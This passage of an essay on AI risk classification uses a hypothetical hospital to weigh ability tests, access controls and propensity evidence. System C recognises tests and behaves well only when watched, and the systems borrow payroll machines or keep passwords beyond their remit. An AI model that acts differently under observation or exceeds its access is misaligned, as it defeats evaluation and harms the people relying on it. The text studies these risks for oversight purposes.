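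Critics can reply that a threshold is useful only while some systems are below it. Once nearly every frontier model has crossed it, a developer learns little from knowing that a particular model has, and must again ask what that model would do. The developer could raise the threshold, but that would weaken the commitment. Zvi expects companies to change a threshold or find a way around it whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He would prefer them to honour it even then, because companies commit in advance so that they can resist the excuses that come up when a release is near.

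A third option is to classify systems by their access and use, regardless of their motives. Stix and colleagues recommend working on access and permissions first, and the US agencies' definition of a control incident does not depend on what the agent was trying to achieve. A hospital taking this approach would ask whether a system can reach the payroll machines, not whether it would use them. The hospital could check that access in an afternoon, and could also change it.

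But a system often needs access to be useful, so somebody has to decide which systems get more of it. If two equally capable systems are being considered for the same job, only evidence about propensity can help with that choice. The class would also depend more on the job than on the system. A hospital could move C from the highest risk class to the lowest by giving it different work, without changing C's aim.

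Measuring ability seems to be the best way to clear weak systems, and controlling access seems to be the best way to limit the damage from strong ones. But saying what kind of agent a system is still requires evidence about its motives.

### A decision with invented numbers

Suppose the hospital is deciding whether to give A, B and C a year's work each. It expects each system to have 2,000 opportunities to borrow the payroll machines and 2,000 opportunities to keep a payroll password. Putting things right takes 10 hours of staff time after a borrowing and 1,000 hours after a system keeps a password. The hospital is willing to accept up to 1,000 hours of expected repair work a year from each system. For each kind of act, it calculates:

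expected harm = opportunities × propensity × severity

Testers run each system 1,000 times, and in every run it has a chance to borrow the machines and to keep a password. B borrows the machines in 20 runs. A never does, and neither does C, which recognises the tests. No system keeps a password.

On these estimates, B causes 2,000 × 0.02 × 10 = 400 hours of repair work a year, and A and C cause none. The hospital would accept all three and worry most about B.

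Now suppose it replaces each estimate with the highest rate consistent with the tests at 95% confidence. This rate is about 0.3% for an act that was never observed in 1,000 runs, and about 2.9% for one that happened in 20 of them. Password-keeping, which was never observed, now adds 2,000 × 0.003 × 1,000 = 6,000 hours to every system's total.

| System | Borrowed machines | Kept a password | Hours a year, using estimates | Hours a year, using upper bounds | Upper bounds, if passwords expire nightly |
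|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 1,000 | 0 | 6,060 | 120 |
| B | 20 of 1,000 | 0 of 1,000 | 400 | 6,580 | 640 |
| C | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 1,000 | 0 | 6,060 | 120 |
| Decision | | | Accept all three | Reject all three | Accept all three |

The decision reverses although the test results are the same. Nearly all of the change comes from the severe act that nobody saw, so the difference between B and the others now hardly matters. Adding the two upper bounds is slightly pessimistic, but that makes no difference here.

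The last column shows the results if the hospital makes its passwords expire every night, which would reduce the loss from a kept password to 10 hours. All three systems would then be acceptable even at the upper bounds.

A little over 6,000 independent test runs with no misconduct would also bring A under the limit. But C would pass those runs too. The upper bound accounts for chance variation in the sample, but not for a system that behaves differently outside the test. If C keeps a password at 5% of its opportunities outside the test, it will cause 100,000 hours of repair work in a year, far above the bound of 6,060. With nightly expiry, the same behaviour would cause 1,000 hours, which is just within the hospital's limit.

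Changing the passwords would protect the hospital from C without anyone finding out that it was a C. The hospital would still have no basis for putting A and C in different categories, so it should record both as undecided, even if it uses them.

### Checking a published classification

A reader can ask four questions about any developer's claim that a model does or doesn't belong in an agency-based category.

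1. Has the developer defined the category, and could some result count against the classification? Anthropic defines misalignment carefully but in terms of something nobody can fully observe, so a reader also has to look at the evidence that stands in for it. Meta's "moderate" isn't about agency at all.
2. Has anyone tested the rival explanations? For misbehaviour, these include a misread instruction, role-play and too much zeal for the task. For good behaviour, they include lack of ability, lack of opportunity and recognising the test. Results from control conditions are more useful here than a larger number of runs.
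3. Has the developer stated how uncertain the result is? A rate needs the number of runs and an upper bound, along with some estimate of how often the model recognised the test. An argument built from several claims should identify the one that the others depend on, as Anthropic does with covert capabilities.
4. What happens to the model if the evidence doesn't settle the question? Google's stealth level has a cautious default, since unresolved doubt is enough for a model to reach it. Meta considered its power-seeking results too immature to interpret and released the model anyway, so for that propensity its default was to release. If a developer names no default, a reader can usually work it out from what the developer did with the model.
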